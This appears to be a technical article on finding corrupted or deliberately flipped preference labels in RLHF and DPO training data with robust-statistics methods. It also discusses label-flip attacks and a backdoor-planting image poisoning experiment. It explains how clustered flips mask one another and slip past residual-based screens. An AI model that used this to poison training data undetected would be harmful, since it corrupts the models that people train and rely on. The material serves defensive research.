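# Detecting corrupted or poisoned preference labels when outliers mask each other

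## Corrupted preference labels, masking and swamping

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt someone judged better. The methods known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) use large collections of these labels to adapt a language model to what people want when nobody can write that down as a formula. Some labels are wrong, through carelessness or sabotage, and a model trained on them learns the errors too. The usual screen trains a model on all the labels and flags those that fit it worst for checking or deletion. Statisticians have warned about this kind of procedure since the 1980s, because the bad records influence the model used to detect them. Several bad records can pull the fit towards themselves until none of them stands out, which is called masking. Good records can also come to look bad, which is called swamping.

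### How preference pairs come about

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label naming the preferred one. For OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, contractors from a team of about 40 ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The researchers split every ranking into all the pairs it implies, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. This saves labour, but it also makes errors cluster. A contractor who carelessly ranks the best of nine responses last creates eight wrong pairs, all involving that response.

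Other ways of collecting preference pairs have since appeared. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes annotators, often supplied by data vendors, who mark a scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Training commonly reduces the mark to a binary label, which doesn't distinguish weak preferences from strong ones. Some chat products show users two answers and record which one they choose. UltraFeedback, a widely used synthetic dataset, pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

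According to the same textbook, the "chosen" response is only better than the one it was compared with. Both may be wrong, so a label can be correct even if the response it favours contains a falsehood. Fact-checking the responses therefore cannot replace checking the labels.

### From labels to scores

Most methods turn these comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the chance that someone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

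$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second form, which depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Under this model, about 27% of honest labels favour the lower-scoring response when the true difference is 1, so a surprising label is not necessarily false.

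A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a small extra layer, that learns to produce these scores. Write $y_w$ for the response that the label prefers and $y_l$ for the other. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded labels most probable, which amounts to minimizing the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

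The quantity $m$ is the margin. It is negative when the model disagrees with the label.

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome by passing a weighted sum of inputs through $\sigma$. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y)=w\cdot\phi(x,y)$. The margin is then $w\cdot[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)]$, so the loss is that of a logistic regression without an intercept. Its input is the difference between the two feature vectors, and its outcome is always "yes". Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the input. In a network the features are learned too, but the final step is the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, also treats reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Statisticians' tools for finding bad data in regressions therefore have direct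 counterparts here.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a constant $\beta$ setting the price of drifting away. The best policy for a given reward takes the reference model's probability of each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

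$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, and the DPO loss for a pair is the reward-model loss with this quantity in place of the score:

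$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

Both losses weight each pair's effect on the parameters by $1-\sigma(m)$. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because a version of their method without it could make the language model degenerate. But when the model has the true order right, the weighting gives a flipped label more influence than the correct label would have. For example, if the correct label gives a margin of 3, the pair has a weight of 0.05. Flipping the label changes the margin to −3 and the weight to 0.95, about twenty times as much.

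### Which labels are errors

"Corrupted" preference labels can come from random noise, attacks, systematic bias or sincere disagreement. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, distinguish random noise, which comes from annotators' mistakes and limited knowledge, from attacks. An attacker can flip labels, exchanging $y_w$ and $y_l$ while leaving the prompt and both texts unchanged, or inject new comparisons into the dataset.

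Random labeling errors need not be equally likely for every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) mentions distraction as a cause and lets the chance of a flip depend on the content of the pair and on how the two responses relate to each other. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) uses a simpler description, in which a share $\epsilon$ of the labels in the dataset is flipped and the rest is clean. It assumes that this share, called the contamination rate, is below one half.

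Unlike slips, bias does not average out with more labels. Annotators are known to favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting and agreement with their own stated views. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes the strain of annotation work as another source of bias. In the paper's account, each judgment follows a Bradley-Terry model whose scores depend on the rater's state, and the reward model learns the average over all the states in the data. If those states vary independently around a stable centre, they act like extra noise, which averaging reduces. But if working conditions push many raters the same way for a long time, the average shifts, and a majority vote would reproduce the shift. The paper offers a plan for testing this hypothesis but does not measure how common such shifts are. Its argument about averaging applies to any shared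 bias.

Sincere disagreement is common and accounts for much of what looks like noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories under four headings: underspecified prompts, response style, refusals and errors in the responses. One disagreement could have several causes. Differences over length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases they examined and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases; errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than mistakes by annotators. The percentages are rough because the researchers categorized modest samples by their own reading and agreed with one another only moderately.

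Reversing these labels would correct only some of them. A slip is a choice the annotator would have made differently with more care, and a deliberate flip reverses the choice the annotator made. A biased label records the annotator's judgment accurately, but that judgment followed something other than the quality the developer wanted to measure. An injected pair has no original label to restore. An honest annotator might even have given it the same label, but the pair is corrupt because an attacker chose what to add. A dissenting vote on a matter of taste is not an error, and deleting such votes makes a dataset look cleaner but trains the model on the majority's taste alone.

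A diagnostic can establish that a record is far from the fit, but not why. This caveat is long established in robust statistics, which deals with contaminated data. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) discusses 47 stars plotted by temperature and brightness, four of which lie far from the main pattern. The four measurements are correct, but the stars are giants and belong to a different population.

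### How a fit hides its own outliers

A residual is the gap between an observed value and the value the fitted model predicts; for a preference label it is $1-\sigma(m)$. A standardized residual is the residual divided by the typical size of such gaps, and a common rule flags anything beyond 2.5. Leverage is how strongly an example can pull the fit because of its position, whatever its label or outcome. The four giant stars have high leverage because they lie far from the other stars along the temperature axis. They tilt the ordinary least-squares line so far that it slopes downwards, although the main group slopes upwards, and their residuals end up no larger than those of some stars in the main group.

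An influence function estimates how much a fitted quantity would change if one example had slightly more or less weight. For a coefficient in least-squares regression, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, write it as a leverage-like term multiplied by the residual. Residuals alone are a poor guide because an example can pull the fit so far toward itself that its residual is small. The influence score can fail for the same example, since it is multiplied by that small residual.

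The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. One corrupted observation can do this to a mean, whatever the sample size, while a median withstands corruption of up to about half the data. Rousseeuw and Hubert illustrate the difference with five measurements of a length (6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28), in which 6.31 is mistyped as 63.1. The error raises the mean from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The bad value is then only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, well below the cutoff of 2.5 for flagging outliers. When the score is calculated with the median, 6.28, and a similarly robust measure of spread, it rises to 1,277.5.

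Masking occurs when a detector misses a bad example because other bad examples have distorted the fit. A single bad value can also hide itself, but the first kind of masking matters most for preference data. Swamping occurs when the same distortion causes a good example to be flagged. *Outliagnostics* (2019), a paper on visualizing outliers, gives a practical test based on deleting an outlier. If a second outlier then stands out, the deleted one was masking it. If a suspicious record then looks ordinary, the deleted outlier was swamping it.

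### Ten labels

A small preference dataset shows both masking and swamping. Response C is compared only with response A, ten times. C truly loses all ten comparisons, but someone flips $f$ of the labels. No other comparison involves C, so the fit chooses the score for C that makes these ten labels most probable. If $p$ is C's chance of winning, the probability of the labels is proportional to $p^f(1-p)^{10-f}$, which is greatest at $p=f/10$.

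A win for C counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The standard deviation of such an outcome is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so each flipped label has a standardized residual of

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

and each honest label has one of size $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

| Flipped labels | Fitted chance that C wins | Residual of each flipped label | Residual of each honest label | Flagged at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
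| 1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.33 | the flipped label |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | nothing |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.53 | 0.65 | nothing |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | nothing |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | nothing |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 3.0 | the honest label |

The screen catches a single flip, which scores 3.0. Two flips score 2.0 each and both pass, although either would have been caught alone. The deletion test confirms that this is masking, because removing one of the two flips leaves C with one win in nine and raises the other flip's score to $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83. With nine flips, the fit matches the corrupted labels and the screen flags the one clean label. This is swamping, and it would lead an automatic filter to delete the only correct label of the ten.

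Adjusting the residuals for leverage hardly helps. Each label has a leverage of one tenth, so the usual correction raises a residual of 2.0 only to 2.1. A larger sample with the same share of flips wouldn't help either, because the residual depends on $p$ alone. It passes 2.5 only when $p$ is below about 0.138, so in a hundred comparisons the screen flags every flip if there are 13 but none if there are 14.

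Checks that leave out one label at a time become unreliable as soon as there are slightly more bad labels. With three flips, removing one leaves the other two at 1.87, still under the cutoff, and the third is exposed only after a second is removed. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) describes the same weakness in regression. In a simulation built to produce swamping, a leave-one-out test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate could flag almost every good point. Deleting the worst example, refitting and repeating does better, and it was the only approximation that never failed in Huang and colleagues' least-squares tests. With the two flips, however, nothing crosses the cutoff at the start, so someone would have to order the first deletion anyway.

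Ranking the labels by residual, without a cutoff, puts the flips on top within these ten if there are fewer than five. But a real dataset contains many other comparisons, and an underdog with a 10% chance may honestly win one of them. That honest label scores 3.0 and ranks above both planted flips.

A different statistic would not solve this problem, because the ten labels alone cannot show whether any were flipped. C would be expected to win two comparisons in ten if people really preferred it a fifth of the time, and nine wins in ten could equally come from a response that always wins but had one label flipped. Robust regression methods, which aim to fit the majority of the data, have the same limit. Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference*, note that methods of this kind that guard against wholly bad records need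 at least half of the records to be clean. Otherwise, the contaminated records can support another model that is as plausible as the true one. A dataset may meet that condition overall even if far fewer than half of the labels for one response are clean.

Further comparisons can break the tie if none of their labels are flipped. Suppose that C has also been compared with a response B thirty times and lost every time, and that many other labels fix B's score at the same level as A's. C's record is now two wins in forty, and the statistic for each of the two flips is 4.4. The statistic and the cutoff are the same as before, but clean labels from other comparisons now limit how far the flips can move C's score.

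An experiment on image labels gives an idea of how much such outside support can help. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reports tests on 50,000 small training images in ten classes. An attacker had changed 1,500 of the labels to plant a hidden trigger. The check counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours carry a different label, and the tests varied only the numerical features used to find those neighbours. The score is the chance that a changed label ranks as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In an attack on the classes "dog" and "cat", features from a network trained on the corrupted labels scored 0.546. Features from DINOv2, a public image encoder that had used none of the dataset's labels, scored 0.967. The first network's design scored 0.995 when trained on clean labels, so its low score came from fitting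 the corrupted labels rather than from training on labels in general.

Better detection scores did not always lead to safer models after retraining. The comparison with images applies only partly to preferences, because an image's content determines its correct label, but no encoder can determine which of two answers people should prefer. It is therefore unclear what standard, independent of the bad labels, could be used to check preference data.

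## Ten outliers in seventy-five points: the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data

Robust regression fits the majority of the data and judges every point against that fit. Statisticians have long tested such methods on a small artificial dataset that Hawkins, Bradu and Kass published in 1984. The three planted the outliers themselves, so we know which points a method should flag.

The dataset has 75 points, each with three predictors and an outcome. SAS's *Robust Regression Examples*, part of the statistics package's manual, lists them all. Sixty-one points form the main group, with predictors between 0 and 3.5 and outcomes between −1 and 1. Points 1 to 10 are the outliers, with predictors near 10, 20 and 30 and outcomes near 10. Points 11 to 14 lie slightly farther out in much the same direction, but their outcomes are near zero, like those of the main group.

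All fourteen distant points can have high leverage. SAS's *Diagnostic Plots for Robust Regression* distinguishes good leverage points, which lie close to the regression plane and make its coefficients more precise, from bad ones, which lie far from it. Points 1 to 10 are bad leverage points, and points 11 to 14 are good ones.

### What least squares flags

Ordinary least squares on the 75 points gives

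$$\hat y=-0.39+0.24\,x_1-0.33\,x_2+0.38\,x_3,$$

with a residual standard deviation of 2.25. The ten outliers have tilted the plane, which reaches a height of 6.1 to 7.3 where they lie. Their outcomes are only 2.6 to 4.5 above it. The same plane predicts between 3.9 and 9.0 for the four good leverage points, whose true outcomes are about zero.

The usual diagnostics therefore flag the wrong group of points. The table gives four of these diagnostics, calculated from the SAS data. A leave-one-out residual compares a point with a fit that excludes it. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) calls 2.5 a reasonable cutoff for this residual. Cook's distance measures how far all the fitted values move when one point is deleted.

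| Points | Standardized residual | Leave-one-out residual | Leverage | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 (outliers) | 1.1 to 2.0 | 1.2 to 2.1 | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| 11 (good) | −3.5 | −4.0 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 12 (good) | −4.2 | −5.3 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| 13 (good) | −2.7 | −3.0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 14 (good) | −1.7 | −2.7 | 0.56 | 2.1 |

The leave-one-out residual flags exactly the four good points and none of the ten outliers. Leverage also misses all ten outliers. The average leverage is 4/75, or 0.053, and a common cutoff, twice the average, flags only points 12, 13 and 14. R Documentation's *Hawkins, Bradu, Kass's Artificial Data* lists the same three as the apparent outliers under classical methods.

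Peña and Yohai, in *The Detection of Influential Subsets in Linear Regression Using an Influence Matrix*, found the same with Cook's distance, which is large only for good points. When any one outlier is deleted, the other nine keep the fitted plane where it was, so Peña and Yohai deleted whole groups instead. After they deleted the ten outliers, a test on points 11 to 14 found nothing significant, but when they deleted points 11 to 14 first, the ten outliers looked highly influential as a group.

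That test requires someone to know which groups to try. Greedy deletion, which removes the worst point and refits, would start with point 12. If it then removed all four good leverage points, a tilted plane could pass close to both the main group and the ten outliers, and no single outlier would stand out.

### Least trimmed squares

Least trimmed squares, which Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, ignores the largest residuals when it chooses the plane. For a candidate set of coefficients $\beta$, sort the squared residuals from smallest to largest and add up only the first $h$:

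$$\min_\beta\ \sum_{i=1}^{h} r^2_{(i)}(\beta).$$

The $h$ points and the plane depend on each other, so the standard algorithm alternates between them. With 75 points and four coefficients, a usual choice is $h=40$. The steps are as follows.

1. Draw four points at random and find the plane that passes through them.
2. Calculate the squared residuals of all 75 points from that plane and keep the 40 smallest.
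3. Fit ordinary least squares to those 40 points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the same 40 points come back.
5. Start again from other random sets of four, and keep the plane with the smallest trimmed sum.
6. Estimate the noise from the 40 residuals and flag any of the 75 points whose residual exceeds 2.5 times that estimate.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase the trimmed sum, because refitting finds the best plane for the current 40 points and reselecting finds the 40 smallest residuals for the current plane. The process must stop because there are only finitely many sets of 40, but it can stop at a poor solution, so it needs many starts. For a related method, least median of squares, Leroy and Rousseeuw's *A New Algorithm for Resistant Regression* chose the number of starts that gives a 95% chance that at least one contains only sound points. If half the data were bad, about one in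 sixteen sets of four would contain only sound points, and 47 starts would be enough. Here 56% of sets of four contain only sound points.

Step 6 needs a correction because the 40 smallest residuals understate the spread of the data. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) multiplies their root mean square by a constant that makes it correct for normally distributed errors. It then discards the points beyond the 2.5 cutoff and re-estimates the noise from the rest.

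On the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data, this procedure discards points 1 to 10 and keeps the other 65. A final least-squares fit to those 65 gives $\hat y=-0.18+0.08x_1+0.04x_2-0.05x_3$, with a residual standard deviation of about 0.56. The ten outliers lie 9.7 to 10.8 above this plane, which is at least 17 standard deviations. In the ordinary least-squares fit to all 75 points, none of them reached 2.1 standard deviations.

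Least trimmed squares can also flag too many points. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) warns that removing them all may leave the analyst estimating a different relationship from the one intended, and recommends removing at least the bad leverage points. Good leverage points are especially likely to be flagged wrongly. When a plane is fitted to the main group alone, the standard error of a prediction at point 12 is about five times the noise. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* therefore retests each deleted point, dividing its residual by a standard error that grows with its distance from the clean data, and readmits the point if the result is small.

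### How much corruption it withstands

A counting argument gives the breakdown point of least trimmed squares. Suppose that $m$ of the $n$ points are corrupt and the model has $p$ coefficients. If $m\le n-h$, at least $h$ sound points remain, so the flat plane $\hat y=0$ has a trimmed sum no larger than the sum of those points' squared outcomes, however extreme the corrupt points are. The fitted plane's trimmed sum can be no larger than the flat plane's, so the $h$ residuals in it are bounded. At least $h-m$ of them belong to sound points. If $h-m\ge p$ and those sound points are not degenerate (all on one line, for example), they bound every coefficient. The coefficients therefore stay bounded if $m$ is at most $n-h$ and at most $h-p$.

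Exceeding either limit by one point is enough to break it. With $n-h+1$ corrupt points, every set of $h$ contains at least one, and corrupt points far enough out can drag the plane with them. With $h-p+1$, the corrupt points can line up with $p-1$ sound ones on a plane as steep as an attacker likes, and that plane fits $h$ points perfectly. The breakdown point is therefore

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{\min(n-h+1,\ h-p+1)}{n}.$$

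For $n=75$, $p=4$ and $h=40$, the breakdown point is 36/75, or 48%, so the method withstands any 35 bad points. The breakdown point for a wide class of regression methods is at most $(n-p+2)/2n$, so none of them can withstand more than 35 bad points here. Raising $h$ to 56 uses more of the data and makes the estimates more precise, but lowers the breakdown point to 20/75, or 27%.

Staying below the breakdown point guarantees only that the estimates remain finite. Corrupt points can still bias the estimates, particularly if the outcomes recorded for those points are only slightly wrong.

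### Robust distances and the forward search

The minimum covariance determinant applies trimming to the positions of the points. It finds the $h$ points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, roughly the most compact cloud, and measures every point's distance from the centre of that cloud in units of the cloud's spread. When applied to the predictors, it does not use the outcomes, so wrong outcomes cannot affect it.

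When distances are calculated from all 75 points, only points 12 and 14 exceed the usual cutoff of 3.06, and the other twelve distant points are masked. SAS calculated robust distances with the minimum volume ellipsoid, a method closely related to the minimum covariance determinant. All fourteen distant points then had distances between 29.5 and 41.5, while the main group stayed below the cutoff. Robust distances cannot separate the ten outliers from the four good leverage points, because both groups are far from the main group. Analysts also need the outcomes to separate them, so they plot robust residuals against robust distances.

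Both trimming methods need a value of $h$ in advance. The forward search tries a series of values. It starts from a small subset that looks clean, fits the model, ranks all the points by their distance from the fit and takes the closest ones as the next subset, usually one point larger. At each step it records the distance of the nearest point outside the subset. A sudden rise in this distance suggests that only outliers are left. *Regression Diagnostics and the Forward Search 1* (Atkinson, 2009) describes how the method also works for regression, with residuals as the distances.

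Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli (2009), in *Finding an unknown number of multivariate outliers*, applied the search to six measurements on each of 100 forged Swiss banknotes. The recorded distance peaked when the subset held 85 notes, and they concluded that the other 15 were outliers, perhaps the work of a second forger. The distance then fell because each outlier that entered the subset made the next one look less remote, so a single fit near the end of the search could have missed the group.

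### An error term for every point

Another approach gives each point its own error term, $\gamma_i$, which is zero for a sound point:

$$y_i=x_i^{\mathsf T}\beta+\gamma_i+\varepsilon_i.$$

This model has more unknowns than data, so the fit needs a penalty that keeps most of the error terms at zero. A popular choice is the absolute value, which means minimizing $\sum_i\left[\tfrac12(y_i-x_i^{\mathsf T}\beta-\gamma_i)^2+\lambda|\gamma_i|\right]$. This problem is convex and therefore easy to solve. She and Owen show that it gives the same coefficients as the much older Huber loss.

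To see why, fix $\beta$ and write $r$ for a point's residual before subtracting its error term. If $|r|\le\lambda$, the best choice is $\gamma=0$, which costs $r^2/2$. If $|r|>\lambda$, the best $\gamma$ absorbs everything beyond $\lambda$. The remaining residual has size $\lambda$, and the total cost is

$$\tfrac12\lambda^2+\lambda(|r|-\lambda)=\lambda|r|-\tfrac12\lambda^2.$$

That is Huber's loss, quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. It caps a residual's pull on the fit at $\lambda$, but an outlier keeps that full pull however extreme it becomes. The pull is also multiplied by the point's predictor values, so it grows as the point moves farther out in predictor space.

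No choice of $\lambda$ can flag all ten outliers in the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data. At the solution, $\sum_i\psi(r_i)x_{i3}=0$, where $\psi(r)$ is the residual capped at $\pm\lambda$. If all ten outliers had residuals above $\lambda$, they would contribute about $299\lambda$ to this sum, since their values of $x_3$ add up to 299. The values for the other 65 points add up to 243, so those points can offset at most $243\lambda$. The sum therefore cannot be zero until the fitted plane tilts enough to bring at least one outlier back within the threshold.

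She and Owen's results were worse than this minimum. With the noise level taken from least trimmed squares, the absolute-value penalty gave nonzero error terms only to points 11 to 14, and adjusting $\lambda$ did not help.

They then changed only how the method sets $\gamma$. The absolute-value penalty sets it to the part of the residual beyond $\lambda$, while hard thresholding sets it to the whole residual whenever that exceeds $\lambda$. An extreme point therefore has no influence on the fit. Statisticians call a loss with this property redescending. Hard thresholding corresponds to a nonconvex penalty that adds a fixed amount for each flagged point, whatever the size of its error. On the same data, it flagged exactly points 1 to 10.

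No convex loss can do this, because the slope of a convex function never decreases as the residual grows. But nonconvex losses can have several local minima, so the starting point matters. She and Owen generally start from a robust fit, although on these data an uninformed start also worked. In a harder simulation with 1,000 points, 200 of them high-leverage outliers, their tuned version missed 0.4% of the outliers and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the sound points. The MM-estimator, a widely used robust regression method, missed 57% of the outliers.

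### Where to put the cutoff

Every method that flags individual points needs a cutoff. A low cutoff catches more outliers but also wrongly flags more good points, an error called swamping. Yiyuan She and Art Owen consider missing an outlier more serious than swamping, because an undetected outlier can grossly distort the fit, while discarding a good point often only reduces precision somewhat.

A fixed cutoff also produces more false alarms as the dataset grows. With normally distributed noise, about 1.2% of sound points exceed 2.5, which is less than one of the 65 here but about 1,240 in 100,000. One remedy is to limit the chance of any false alarm in the whole dataset. With $n$ points and an overall error rate $\alpha$, the simplest version tests each point at the level $\alpha/n$. Cerioli and Farcomeni, in *Error rates for multivariate outlier detection*, point out that this strict control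 has little power to detect outliers and may have much the same effect as masking.

They prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged points that are actually sound. Each point gets a p-value, the chance that a sound point would look at least as extreme. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $i\alpha/n$, and flags the first $i$ points. The cutoff becomes more lenient as evidence of outliers accumulates.

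In one of Cerioli and Farcomeni's simulations, 200 of 2,000 points were contaminated. On average, strict control wrongly flagged 0.07 sound points and false discovery control wrongly flagged 8.4. A rule that did not correct for multiple tests once it had detected any outlier wrongly flagged 83. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* uses false discovery control for regression. It first finds a clean reference set by repeatedly testing each point against random subsets of the others.

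These error rates are reliable only if the p-values are. Riani and colleagues examined established robust tests that should have raised a false alarm in 1% of clean datasets. In the worst case, the true rate was 88.6%.

An ideal cutoff does not correct for a distorted fit. Centofanti and colleagues illustrate this with 200 simulated cases, 20 of them outliers, each with ten predictors and ten outcomes. They combined each case's ten residuals into one distance using the true error covariance, which an analyst would normally have to estimate. They set the cutoff so that 1% of clean cases would exceed it under the true model. Least squares still missed several outliers and flagged many clean cases because its coefficients were distorted. Their robust fit caught all 20 outliers and flagged almost no clean cases.

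### When the outcome is a yes or a no

Preference labels are binary, so an outlier is a pair whose label contradicts the fit with a large negative margin $m$, not a response that is off by 10 units. For such a pair, the logistic loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ is close to $|m|$, so it grows linearly, as Huber's loss does. As the margin becomes more negative, the label's pull on the fit approaches a fixed limit rather than zero. That pull also scales with the difference between the two responses' features, so bad labels on pairs with unusually large feature differences can tilt a logistic fit much as points 1 to 10 tilt the plane.

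Outlier diagnostics extend to this setting. *Detection of Multiple Influential Observations on Model Selection* (Zhang, Asgharian and Lindquist, 2024) counts how many predictors enter or leave the selected model when one observation is removed, and applies the method to both linear and logistic regression. Trimming is harder to carry over because honest but contradictory labels determine how far apart the scores should be in logistic regression, a role that large residuals don't have in least squares.

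Suppose response A beats response B in eight of ten comparisons, and all ten labels are honest. The fitted difference in their scores is $\ln(8/2)$, or 1.39. Deleting one of B's wins as an outlier raises it to $\ln 8$, or 2.08. Deleting both leaves only A's wins, and then no finite difference fits best, because a larger one always makes the remaining labels more probable.

The same thing happens with many responses and features. Suppose that some weights $w$ give every remaining pair a positive margin $m_i$. Statisticians then call the data separable. Multiplying the weights by $c$ multiplies every margin by $c$, and the total loss becomes

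$$\sum_i\log\left(1+e^{-c\,m_i}\right),$$

which keeps falling towards zero as $c$ grows. The estimates diverge. Removing every pair that the current fit contradicts produces this situation at once, since the current weights already order all the remaining pairs correctly.

A direct copy of least trimmed squares, with a logistic model fitted to the best half of the pairs, would nearly always have no finite solution. Reversing the sign of all the weights reverses every margin, so, ties aside, any set of weights or its reverse orders at least half of the pairs correctly. Even a fit to 70% of the pairs has no finite solution if some weights order that many correctly. Keeping more pairs can avoid the problem, but a high breakdown point requires leaving out nearly half.

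A penalty on large weights keeps the estimates finite, but the strength of the penalty then largely determines the size of the scores. Trimming fewer pairs keeps more of the honest upsets but lowers the breakdown point. Anyone who trims paired comparisons with a logistic model faces this trade-off, whether the comparisons come from chatbot users or from crowdsourced judgments of images.

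## Crowdsourced comparisons of images and video

Engineers who compress video need to know how good the result looks, so they pay people online to choose the better of two versions. Some of them vote carelessly or dishonestly. Between 2013 and 2017, Qianqian Xu and several co-authors adapted robust regression to find the bad votes. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014) extended a 2013 conference paper in *Robust Statistical Ranking*. They fitted scores by least squares instead of logistic regression, so the scores stay finite even after trimming removes every dissenting vote.

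The main dataset contains 38,400 votes from 209 people on ten videos. Each video comes in 16 versions, the original and 15 distorted copies, which makes 120 pairs. Each pair received 32 votes, for a total of 3,840 per video.

### Scores and loops

The scores come from HodgeRank, a method that Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if a voter prefers item $i$ to item $j$ and −1 if the voter prefers $j$. HodgeRank chooses the scores $s$ that minimize

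$$\sum_{\text{votes}}(s_i-s_j-Y_{ij})^2.$$

Score differences sum to zero around a loop, since $(s_A-s_B)+(s_B-s_C)+(s_C-s_A)=0$. If the votes around the loop don't sum to zero, no set of scores can fit them exactly, and the discrepancy stays in the residuals.

Suppose one person prefers A to B, a second prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. If each vote counts as 1, the votes add up to 3 around the loop. The best-fitting scores are all zero, and every vote has a residual of 1. If the third person had preferred A to C, the sum would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the scores would be 2/3, 0 and −2/3, and each residual would have size 1/3. Even consistent votes leave residuals, because a vote of 1 can't show that A beats C by more than A beats B.

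The three votes in the loop conflict, but their residuals are equal, so we can't tell which vote is wrong. Overlapping loops can make the wrong vote identifiable. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and each of the six pairs has one vote, all correct except one that prefers D to A. The scores are 1/4, 1/4, −1/4 and −1/4. The wrong vote is the only vote in both contradictory triangles, A–B–D and A–C–D, and its residual is 1.5, while no other exceeds 1. If the only wrong vote had instead preferred B to A, all six votes would be consistent with the order B, A, C, D, and the error would go undetected.

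Repeated votes on one pair also form a loop, from A to B and back. If each pair among A, B and C has three votes, and one of the nine votes wrongly prefers C to A, that vote has a residual of 1.89 and no other vote has a residual above 0.56.

Jiang and colleagues treat the total residual as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They also separate contradictions around triangles from those around longer loops, which can occur without contradictory triangles only where some pairs have no votes. If most of the inconsistency lies in triangles, the order of closely ranked items is doubtful, but the broad ranking is probably sound. They warn that loops can arise without errors. Different majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and one person who weighs several criteria can have the same circular preferences.

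### A penalty on suspected errors

Xu and colleagues gave each vote its own error term $\gamma$ and penalized the absolute value of $\gamma$, which yields the same scores as Huber's loss. They called the method Huber-LASSO, after the LASSO, a regression technique that uses the same penalty to set most coefficients to zero.

1. Fit all the votes by least squares and keep the residuals, the part of the votes that no scores can explain.
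2. For a given penalty $\lambda$, find the few error terms that best reproduce those residuals.
3. Lower $\lambda$ gradually from a large value. The order in which the error terms become nonzero ranks the votes from most to least suspect.
4. Choose a stopping point, delete the flagged votes and refit the scores by least squares.

The final refit matters because the penalty shrinks the error terms and so leaves part of each error in the data. The stopping point is hard to choose by cross-validation, the usual way to set a penalty, because holding out a vote as test data discards all the information about its error term. For votes of ±1, the researchers suggest $\lambda=1$. This flags every vote that contradicts the fitted order, but also any vote that agrees with it if the two scores differ by more than 2.

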